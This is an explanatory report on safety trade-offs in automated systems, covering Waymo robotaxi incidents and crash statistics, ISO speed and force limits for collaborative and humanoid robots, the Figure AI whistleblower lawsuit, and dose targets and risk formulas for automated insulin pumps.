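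An earthquake could cause worse problems than the power cut did. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and that cars can become a danger when they lose contact with remote staff. A car that needs a confirmation it cannot receive could block a road indefinitely. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now require Waymo to prove it can handle an earthquake. Waymo told the CPUC that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the commission's new rules for driverless taxis needed to address.

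### School buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road to or from it. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses*, Georgia increased its penalties in 2024 after a vehicle killed eight-year-old Addy Pierce on her way to her bus.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta, Georgia, came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus and down its far side. It passed close to children who were getting off and went past the bus's extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

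The school district in Austin, Texas, soon reported 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars. In one, a car stopped and then moved off while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo wrote to the district about software updates on 5 November, but five of the 19 violations happened afterwards, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

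Waymo told NHTSA that it finished installing a fix on every affected car on 17 November, and it filed a formal recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the fault affected software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release. San Franciscans noticed the more assertive driving around the same time, but the timing alone does not show that one caused the other. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, suggested that a flawed update might be responsible, but federal investigators have not yet announced a cause.

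The violations continued, and by late January 2026 Austin had counted 23 and Atlanta nine, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB had also opened its own investigation. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), covers an incident in Austin on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

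The car was right to stop, but a remote worker quickly overruled it. In San Francisco, the problem had been that remote workers answered too slowly. Uber's test car in Tempe had also relied on a person to make up for its software's weaknesses. Waymo could require a second opinion before a car passes anything its software flags as a possible school bus. Cars would wait more often, but waiting beside a school bus usually takes about a minute.

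On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 cars. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete, but it is keeping the total number confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) stresses that the query is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

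The faulty software had been in use for less than three months before the fix, and nearly a year had passed since. Most of the incidents could therefore have come after the fix even if they had become rarer. Waymo's reply makes that explanation less likely, because if the violations largely stopped in March, most of the later ones happened within about four months of the fix. This would suggest that the November update did little and that later changes were more effective. However, violations may have continued without being cited.

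### The November 2026 recalls

Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its cars. One concerned junctions where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car had been obeying an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already completed the software update for this recall on 6 November.

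The other recall concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In a separate incident, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

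Waymo had already recalled its cars once for driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. It has no permanent remedy for the latest problem. For now, it protects road workers by giving up part of its service, and passengers' journeys are slower.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

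Waymo compares its cars' crashes per million miles with an estimated rate for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault. Its September 2026 update covers 271 million driverless miles, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026). The company reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone. *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (Carscoops, 2026) gives a 95% reduction for crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries.

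Waymo's safety website shows 95% confidence intervals for its crash rates. Readers can also roughly estimate the precision of the main results from the percentages and the numbers of crashes avoided. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes and Waymo had about 185. The ranges below treat crashes as independent random events and the human rate as exactly known, so they are probably a little too narrow.

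| Type of crash | Fewer than human drivers | Reported reduction | Implied Waymo crashes | Rough 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 841 | 82% | 185 | 79–84% |
| Pedestrian injured | 76 | 93% | 6 | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 48 | 84% | 9 | 70–93% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 32 | 84% | 6 | 66–94% |

These results are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is harder to tell whether the comparison is fair. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis, because companies control what they release. He also pointed out that Waymo's cars have mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Comparing them with human drivers in the same areas deals with part of this objection, but the result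 may not apply to faster roads.

Koopman pointed out that an empty robotaxi has no passengers to injure in a crash. About half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without passengers, which could make its figure for all injuries look better than its driving alone would justify. This matters much less for pedestrians, whom an empty taxi can injure as easily as a full one, and the reduction in pedestrian injuries is even larger.

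Koopman and Liu also doubt that miles driven with old software are good evidence about new software. Koopman would restart the mileage count after each major update. That would leave too few miles to measure rare crashes, but a single average across all versions could hide a fault that one update introduced. Cummings adds that nobody can judge the cars properly without knowing how much their remote workers do.

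Other researchers have reached broadly similar results with different data. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re analysed insurance claims over 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). In July 2026 the IIHS, which is independent of Waymo, published a study of about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) notes that Austin was an exception to the good results. Hughes (2026) objects in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers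 If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers.

Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles to show whether their rate of fatal crashes is lower than that of human drivers. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, noted that the cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, or 1.6 over the same distance. Two crashes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 85% below the human rate to four and a half times as high. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion. In early 2026 the cars were covering roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace,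 reaching 2 billion would take more than eight years, although a larger fleet would shorten the time.

The evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets is strong, but it covers only crashes. Crash rates don't include an ambulance that waits 40 minutes behind a stalled taxi, or a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. If Waymo judged its cars' caution by crash rates alone, it would miss much of the harm from stopping too often.

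### Whether a better average can excuse breaking a protective rule

When Waymo announced the school bus recall, it said that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. It added that "holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior" should be better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Waymo did not use its record as an excuse, but someone else might, arguing that the school bus rule exists to prevent injuries to children. If a city takes robotaxis off the road during school hours, some will be replaced by human drivers, who hit more pedestrians and also pass school buses, as several apparently did in Austin on 12 January.

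Waymo's cars could be much safer than human drivers on average over 271 million miles and still be less safe beside a stopped bus. To find out, NHTSA would need to compare the share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally with the share that human drivers pass illegally.

A good average safety record could justify breaking a rule only if obeying the rule would worsen that record or seriously impair the service. Crossing a double yellow line to get round a truck may meet that test, because a car that always waited would block the road. Passing a school bus does not meet it, because Waymo can stop for every bus and keep its low crash rate, with only a short delay. Even if hitting a child were only 100,000 times as bad as waiting a minute, which surely understates the harm, the car should wait that minute if passing carries more than about a 0.001% chance of hitting a child. The school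 bus failures are therefore a defect to repair, like the tracking error in Uber's software, and Waymo has treated them as one.

Until the repair works, though, there is a trade-off. Waymo could have kept its cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day, as Austin's school district asked. Its passengers would have lost some rides, and some would have travelled with human drivers instead. The district had a strong case, because its request covered only a few hours a day and by January one attempted fix had already failed to end the violations. California's ban took the same approach to freeways.

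Violations of the school-bus rule can also reveal a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone. Children are so rarely hit at school buses that injury figures alone might not reveal it in time. A child who steps out from behind a bus relies on every driver having stopped. Lower risk for other pedestrians does not compensate that child, and ethical frameworks differ on how far gains to some people can justify risks to others.

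### Who had a say

Waymo itself decided how its cars would drive, and some pedestrians learned of changes when a car behaved differently in front of them. Cities had little power to object. When the CPUC approved Waymo's commercial service in 2023, three San Francisco agencies asked it to reconsider, complaining that the approval set no limits on area, hours or fleet size and did not require Waymo to report how often its cars obstructed streets (San Francisco's application for a rehearing). The power cut suggests that at least the reporting requirement would have been useful.

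The state regulator does ask for comments. In 2026 San Diego's public transport agency and its taxi committee protested against a further Waymo request, while 29 other responses supported it. The regulator's staff also had Waymo supply more information on keeping passengers safe when its service breaks down, according to Huneycutt (2026). Fire departments and police have had more contact with the company, which says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. The training helps them move a stalled car but gives them no say in how readily the cars stop.

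The Austin school district had evidence from its bus cameras and asked Waymo to stop driving at certain times. NHTSA then emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In January the district was still asking. The California Department of Motor Vehicles, by contrast, had the power to order Waymo's cars off the state's freeways and used it.

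San Francisco's elected supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026, ten weeks after the power cut. The company apologised for the disruption and agreed that the city relied too heavily on emergency workers to move Waymo's cars. It declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, how many remote workers it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity to respond.

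## Robots that work beside people: how fast and how hard they may move

Factories usually keep industrial robots behind fences, because an arm fast and strong enough to be useful can also break bones. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also sold *collaborative robots*, lighter arms that share a workspace with people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a formula for how fast such a robot may move, based on the force at which a collision begins to hurt. Following the formula can slow the robot's work considerably. Humanoid robots are harder to make safe, because one that loses power may fall on somebody. ISO has not finished a safety standard for them.

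Removing the fence between robots and workers has benefits. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the safety limits by Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), cites research in which people working with robots finished tasks in as little as half the time all-human teams needed. Small firms gain most, since they can set up a robot quickly for a short production run. Zanella and colleagues point out that a robot would meet every safety limit if it stayed switched off, but the speed and weight that let an arm do its job also determine how hard it hits.

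### Keeping a distance or limiting the force

ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, describes four ways to protect people. The robot can stop whenever someone enters its area, or move only when a worker guides it by hand. To keep working by itself near people, it can either keep its distance or limit the force of any contact.

A robot that keeps its distance uses sensors to track people, and slows or stops before anyone can reach it. The gap has to grow with the robot's speed. If a person walks towards the robot at speed $v_h$, and the robot moves towards them at speed $v$, takes time $t_r$ to react and then brakes at a constant deceleration $a$, the gap must be at least

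$$d = v_h\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) + v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s, and the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², the robot needs a gap of about 0.8 metres when moving at 1 m/s and about 1.7 metres at 2 m/s, before any allowance for sensor errors. A fast robot therefore needs a lot of clear floor space, and in a busy workshop it will have many false alarms, stopping for people who are only walking past.

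Limiting the force allows contact but keeps it mild. The arm must already be moving slowly when it hits someone, because robots that detect contact through changes in motor current react too slowly to reduce the first spike of force much, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Most systems of this kind are designed as if contact were always possible, so they run slowly even when nobody is near. Some researchers therefore switch between the two methods, letting the arm speed up when people are far away and limiting its force when they are close.

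### The speed limit

The highest speed at which the robot may hit someone is

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1},$$

where $F$ is the permitted force on the body part, $k$ is the body part's stiffness, and $\mu$ is the *reduced mass*, which combines the effective mass of the robot, $m_R$, with that of the body part, $m_H$.

Zanella and colleagues derive the formula by treating the robot and the body part as two masses joined by a spring, which represents the person's flesh. When they collide, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. The force then peaks, and the spring has absorbed kinetic energy of $\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2$. A spring pressed with force $F$ stores energy of $F^2/2k$. Setting the two energies equal and solving for $v$ gives the speed limit. This limit is proportional to the permitted force, so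 a committee that doubled the permitted force would double the permitted speed.

ISO estimates a robot's effective mass as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load therefore counts as 10 kg. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, reproduce ISO's values for each part of the body. A hand has a permitted force of 140 N, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. ISO doubles the force for contact lasting less than half a second, so for a brief knock

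$$v = \frac{280}{\sqrt{0.566 \times 75{,}000}} \approx 1.36 \text{ m/s}.$$

The next table adds the chest and the face. Its last column shows the effect on output for a robot that carries parts one metre, returns for the next, and spends two seconds of each cycle gripping and releasing. The figures exclude the time needed to speed up and slow down. A fenced robot doing the same job at 2 m/s would move 1,200 parts an hour.

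| Body part the robot might hit | Permitted force | Stiffness | Effective mass | Speed limit | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 1,040 |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 690 |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 215 |

The speed limit is higher for the hand than for the chest, even though the hand is stiffer and the permitted force is the same, because the hand is light enough to be knocked aside while the chest hardly moves. The face has the lowest limit, partly because ISO does not double the permitted force for the face or skull. If the robot could hit a worker's chest as well as their hands, it loses a third of its output. If it could hit their face, it takes over seven seconds to travel a metre, and a person could probably do the job faster.

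A robot's safe speed therefore depends largely on which parts of the body it can reach and what it can detect. An engineer who mounts the arm low, so that it can touch only hands and forearms, recovers most of the lost speed. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for a Franka Panda, a small research arm. If it cannot detect which body part it might hit, or whether that part might be trapped, it must keep to about 0.10 m/s. A version that could recognise an arm or torso with room to recoil could safely move more than ten times as fast. Most factories accept the slower speed and do not use such sensing, partly because it is not yet reliable enough and partly because small firms want something simple.

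The formula can also be too lenient. If the robot pins a hand against a table, ISO applies the undoubled force of 140 N, which gives a limit of 0.68 m/s for the 10 kg robot. But the formula still treats the hand as free to recoil. Zanella and colleagues argue that a trapped body part should be treated as having infinite mass, which cuts the limit to 0.16 m/s. At 0.68 m/s, their model implies a peak force of about 590 N on the trapped hand, more than four times what ISO permits. The model leaves out the robot's brakes, which would reduce the force somewhat, but the excess is large enough to take seriously.

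Better technology can reduce the conflict. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), soft touch-sensitive pads wired to the emergency stop allowed an arm to move at 0.45 m/s in experiments on trapping, compared with 0.13 m/s under the ISO calculation. However, someone must still choose how sensitive the pads should be. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) found that this setting determined both how many contacts interrupted the robot's work and how quickly the robot detected a collision. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi instead program the motors to make the arm yield to a push as if it were lighter, which raises the permitted speed. They tested this in simulation, and real motors may not respond quickly enough in the first instant of an impact.

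### Pain as the limit

The force limits come mainly from a study completed in 2014 at the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person first felt pain. ISO also drew on earlier recommendations from Germany's workplace accident insurers, which set force levels that carried a low risk of minor injury.

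The Mainz researchers measured only slow pressure, but most collisions begin with a quick knock. The doubling for brief contact is based on other, older experiments, and without it the permitted speed for a hand or chest would be halved. The volunteers were healthy adults, so the limits may not suit someone with arthritis or a recent injury. People's pain thresholds differ, so turning 100 of them into one number per body part requires deciding how many people may feel pain at the limit. ISO acknowledges in the specification that the data are limited and that it may revise the values. Zanella and colleagues cite newer experiments that used real impacts, and others that measured both the point where pain began and the most pain people could bear.

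Basing limits on pain instead of injury has practical advantages. Researchers can press on volunteers until they feel pain, but cannot injure them. Injury data come mostly from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide a lot of information about fractures but little about bruises. Pain also starts at lower forces than injury, so a limit based on pain should prevent both. Injury thresholds have the advantage of varying less from person to person.

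These reasons do not determine how much output is worth giving up to spare workers pain. If the committee had permitted twice the force, accepting knocks that hurt but do no damage, the 10 kg robot could approach a worker's chest at 1.25 m/s and move about 1,000 parts an hour instead of 690. By keeping the lower limit, the committee in effect judged that sparing workers such knocks was worth the lost output. Unlike the cost table for ACAS X, the ISO formula does not show how safety was weighed against performance.

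The limit also does not depend on how often contact happens. It is the same for a robot that touches someone once a year as for one that does so every hour, whereas a designer comparing expected losses would let the first robot move faster. A fixed limit is easier to defend here than it would be for a car, because the worker feels the pain while the employer gets the output. An employer who could trade one against the other would have a reason to allow more pain than the worker would choose. But a fixed limit offers little protection against repeated contact, and a worker who gets twenty permitted knocks in a shift may reasonably consider the standard inadequate.

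### The committee and the 2025 revision

An ISO committee called TC 299 writes robot standards. Its working groups include one for biomechanical data on contact between people and robots, and another for robots that balance themselves. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes meetings of the balancing-robot group, in which the company takes part. Manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts spend several days debating the draft's wording, and smaller groups settle details between meetings. Werner, in *Global Initiative Plans ISO Safety Standards for Humanoid Robots*, reports that one meeting in Barcelona involved 40 to 50 experts. Neither account mentions trade unions or the people who will work next to the robots. Experts' ability to judge how stiff a ribcage is gives them no special authority on how much pain a warehouse worker should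 put up with.

In 2025, ISO published a new version of ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for the firms that install robots in workplaces. RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) reports that the standard now includes the requirements for collaborative robots that used to be in ISO/TS 15066. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists other changes, including two classes of robot, a test of the maximum force Class I robots can exert, and cybersecurity requirements. Zanella and colleagues say the force limits and the formula did not change, so their criticism of the rule for trapped body parts still applies.

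The largest change is that ISO now uses "collaborative" only for an application, not for a robot. An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper is dangerous with a screwdriver, because pain depends on pressure as well as force. Buyers had tended to assume that a rounded, lightweight arm was safe for any job. Only the firm that sets up the job knows which tool the robot will hold, what it might trap a hand against, and whether anyone's face will come within reach. The revision gives that firm the task of showing that the whole arrangement is safe, and leaves it many of the choices that determine how fast the robot can work. Standards are not laws, but they supply the detail behind general legal duties such as those in the EU Machinery Regulation.

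### Humanoid robots and the emergency stop

Pressing an ordinary emergency stop can make a humanoid robot fall, because the robot needs power to its motors to constantly correct its balance. Most other machines become safer when someone cuts the power. A robot arm bolted to the floor, for example, has brakes that hold it in place.

A falling robot can hit someone much harder than ISO's formula allows. If a robot 1.7 metres tall toppled like a rigid pole, its head would reach the floor at about 7 m/s. The formula limits a 10 kg arm to 0.63 m/s when it touches someone's chest. A real robot would crumple at the joints and land more gently, but it would have to land far more gently to come near the limit.

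A designer could instead keep the motors running for a few seconds while the robot kneels or sits down. During that time, software that may have caused the emergency still controls the robot. Cutting the power at once is probably better if the robot is swinging its arms at someone, while a controlled stop is better if somebody is standing beside it and the fault is minor. A wide wheeled base that stays upright without power would remove most of the conflict, but the robot could no longer climb stairs or step over a cable. Buyers who will use the robot only on flat warehouse floors will probably find the wheeled base an easy choice.

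Existing standards offer little help with humanoid robots. A safety guide from Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute, lists rules on emergency stops, clearances and the safe state after a loss of power among the rules that transfer poorly or not at all to humanoids. A proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, explains that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot that moves around and that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots.

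Work on the new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 with a three-year timetable, and Fraunhofer IPA expects publication in 2028. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft under consultation. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it will cover robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have legs or balance on wheels. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, not to homes, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part, on installing the robots, will follow.

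China may have binding rules sooner. Zhou and Zhang (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that its industry ministry announced plans on 2 December 2026 for a compulsory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. The standard would cover robots that care for children and older people at home, and require the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The ministry is also consulting on eight other compulsory standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. The public has seven days to comment on the plans.

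### The Figure AI lawsuit

Companies are already using humanoid robots, although the standard is unfinished. Figure AI, a Californian company last valued at $39 billion, ran its Figure 02 robot at a BMW plant for eleven months and wants to sell robots for the home. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure AI dismissed him for warning executives that its robots could seriously injure people.

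Landymore's *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* reports the whistleblower Gruendel's claim that, in impact tests he ran, a Figure 02 robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator's steel door, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep.

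In the ISO model, force is proportional to speed. If the first figure is right, the robot would have had to move at about a twentieth of its test speed to avoid causing pain, or a tenth if the doubled limit for brief contact applied. That would make it far less useful. But the figure does not show how the robot moves in ordinary use, and many fenced industrial robots could also break a skull. Safety depends on whether anything reliably stopped a Figure 02 from moving that fast when people were within reach.

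Gruendel also alleges that he presented a safety plan to investors, who relied on it in deciding to invest, and that the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, then gutted it. He says that Edelberg had a safety feature removed because he disliked how it looked, and that his weekly safety meetings with the chief executive, Brett Adcock, became quarterly. DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's summary of the complaint, adds that Gruendel urged the company to maintain a certified emergency stop and objected when it discontinued its safety certification work. The company had no formal system for recording near misses, according to the complaint.

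If these claims are true, only some of the choices involved a conflict between function and safety. Removing a part because of how it looks doesn't make the robot stronger or faster, and recording near misses would barely slow the work. It is less clear whether the emergency stop involved a conflict, because even a certified one might make the robot fall. Gruendel had earlier announced a company safety centre that planned to publish quarterly reports and called for common testing standards, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

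Figure dismissed Gruendel on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, citing a "change in direction". A spokesperson later said he was dismissed for "poor performance", called his allegations "falsehoods" and said that Figure would discredit them in court. California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a complaint about working conditions, although the employer can rebut this. The remedies Gruendel is seeking include lost pay and punitive damages. None of his claims had come to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). The court could decide whether Figure punished him for speaking up without ruling on how hard a humanoid robot may hit.

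## Automated insulin pumps: low blood sugar now against damage later

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to take it as a drug. Too much can make them confused, then unconscious, and can kill them within hours. Too little damages their eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and can also cause ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that needs urgent treatment. An automated pump adjusts the dose every few minutes, and its designers have to decide how much risk of low blood sugar to accept in order to reduce high blood sugar.

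Both dangers affect the same person and depend on the same dose. Lowering blood sugar is both the pump's function and how it prevents harm, so giving less insulin is not always the cautious choice. MobiHealthNews quotes a warning from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that dosing software errors can cause either low blood sugar or high blood sugar with ketoacidosis.

### How the pump chooses a dose

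A *closed-loop system* consists of a glucose sensor, a pump and software that controls the pump. Doctors generally want blood glucose to stay between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and they call the share of the day spent there *time in range*.

The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose in the fluid between cells about every five minutes. In most studies, glucose in this fluid lagged 4 to 10 minutes behind glucose in the blood, according to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of how engineers measure and control glucose. Each dose of insulin keeps working for up to six hours. The pump can stop delivering insulin but cannot remove what it has already delivered, so the software has to act on a prediction. Control-IQ, made by Tandem, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. Tidepool Loop, a phone app, predicts it up to six hours ahead, according to its FDA application, which the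 consultancy Innolitics has reproduced.

The software then works out how much insulin would bring glucose to a target. Suppose a user's glucose is 190, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 40. Lowering it by 80 takes two units. If 1.5 units from lunch have yet to act, the software should add only 0.5. If the target were 100, the software would add 0.75, so a small change in the target can make a large difference to a single dose.

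Dose limits reduce the damage a bad reading or prediction can do. Omnipod 5, for example, can deliver at most four times the background rate it has calculated for the user, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*. Most systems, known as *hybrid* systems, also need the user to enter the carbohydrate in each meal, because insulin acts too slowly to catch up once food has raised glucose.

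Tidepool Loop stops insulin if the current glucose reading or any predicted one is below a *glucose safety limit*, which the user can set between 67 and 110 mg/dL. A false alarm does harm because glucose rises without insulin. A Medtronic system can suspend insulin for at most two hours before restarting it automatically, according to a filing summarised by Innolitics. If Omnipod 5 receives no sensor data for 20 minutes, it delivers insulin at no more than a preprogrammed background rate, according to another filing Innolitics summarised.

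### What a lower target does

*Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* (Ware, Bergford and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 8,604 users of CamAPS FX, a hybrid system. Its default target is 105 mg/dL, but users can choose anything from 80 to 198. The table shows the share of time adults aged 23 to 65 and children under seven spent with blood sugar too high (above 180) and too low (below 70).

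| Target (mg/dL) | Adults: too high | Adults: too low | Young children: too high | Young children: too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–89 | 12% | 4.2% | 21% | 5.0% |
| 90–99 | 17% | 2.9% | 24% | 4.2% |
| 100–119 | 24% | 2.0% | 30% | 3.6% |
| 120–139 | 28% | 1.3% | 33% | 3.0% |
| 140–159 | 33% | 1.0% | 35% | 2.6% |

Adults with a blood sugar target of 90–99 mg/dL spent 7 percentage points less time with high blood sugar than those with a target of 100–119, and 0.9 points more time with low blood sugar. That is about eight fewer hours of high blood sugar for each extra hour of low blood sugar. For young children, the same comparison gave about ten fewer hours. When a target of 80–89 is compared with 90–99, the lower target gave about four fewer hours of high blood sugar for each extra hour of low blood sugar in both groups.

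Guidelines recommend spending less than 25% of the time above 180 mg/dL and less than 4% below 70 mg/dL. If those limits reflect how harmful high and low blood sugar are, an hour low is about six times as bad as an hour high. By that standard, lowering the target one step from the default is worthwhile, but lowering it a second step is not. This comparison is rough because users chose their own targets, and those who chose low ones may have managed their diabetes more closely. The first step also takes young children slightly over the 4% limit.

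In more than 500,000 days of use, users had 11 severe lows and 13 cases of ketoacidosis. Targets below 100 accounted for about 12% of the days but four of the 11 severe lows, while targets of 120 or more accounted for about 25% of the days but eight of the 13 ketoacidosis cases. This pattern is consistent with a trade-off, but the targets probably did not cause most of these events. Seven of the lows seem to have happened because users gave themselves too much insulin by hand. The automation was off in six of the ketoacidosis cases, and four involved a failed infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin into the body.

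### A formula for risk

Counting time above and below fixed limits treats a reading of 69 the same as one of 40. Kovatchev and colleagues devised a formula that gives each reading its own risk, which *Diabetes Technology* sets out. With blood glucose, $BG$, in mg/dL,

$$f = 1.509\,\big[(\ln BG)^{1.084} - 5.381\big], \qquad \text{risk} = 10f^2.$$

At 50 mg/dL, $f$ is −1.50 and the risk is 22.5. At 180 mg/dL, $f$ is 0.88 and the risk is 7.7. The risk is zero at 112.5 mg/dL and reaches its maximum of 100 at 20 and 600 mg/dL.

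The formula rates 70 and 180 as almost exactly equal in risk because of the constants the researchers chose. Two of the constants make 70 match 180 and 20 match 600, and the third sets the maximum risk score at 100. *10th Annual Symposium on Self-Monitoring of Blood Glucose*, a report of a 2017 meeting, describes the match between 70 and 180 as something the researchers "determined" by transforming the glucose scale, but other constants could have made 70 match 250 instead. The researchers did have good reason to transform the scale. On the ordinary scale, 300 is four times as far from a target of 100 as 50 is, even though 50 is probably the more urgent danger.

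Some evidence supports the part of the formula that covers low glucose. An index based on that part typically explained 40–55% of the variation in people's significant lows over the next three to six months. This does not show that a reading of 70 is as bad as one of 180, because most of the damage from high glucose takes years to appear.

*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*, which tests software that learns to dose by trial and error, gives a rival formula named after Magni:

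$$\text{risk} = 10\,\big[3.35506\,\big((\ln BG)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\big)\big]^2.$$

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Kovatchev risk | Magni risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22.5 | 50 |
| 70 | 7.8 | 22 |
| 180 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| Zero-risk value | 112.5 | about 139 |

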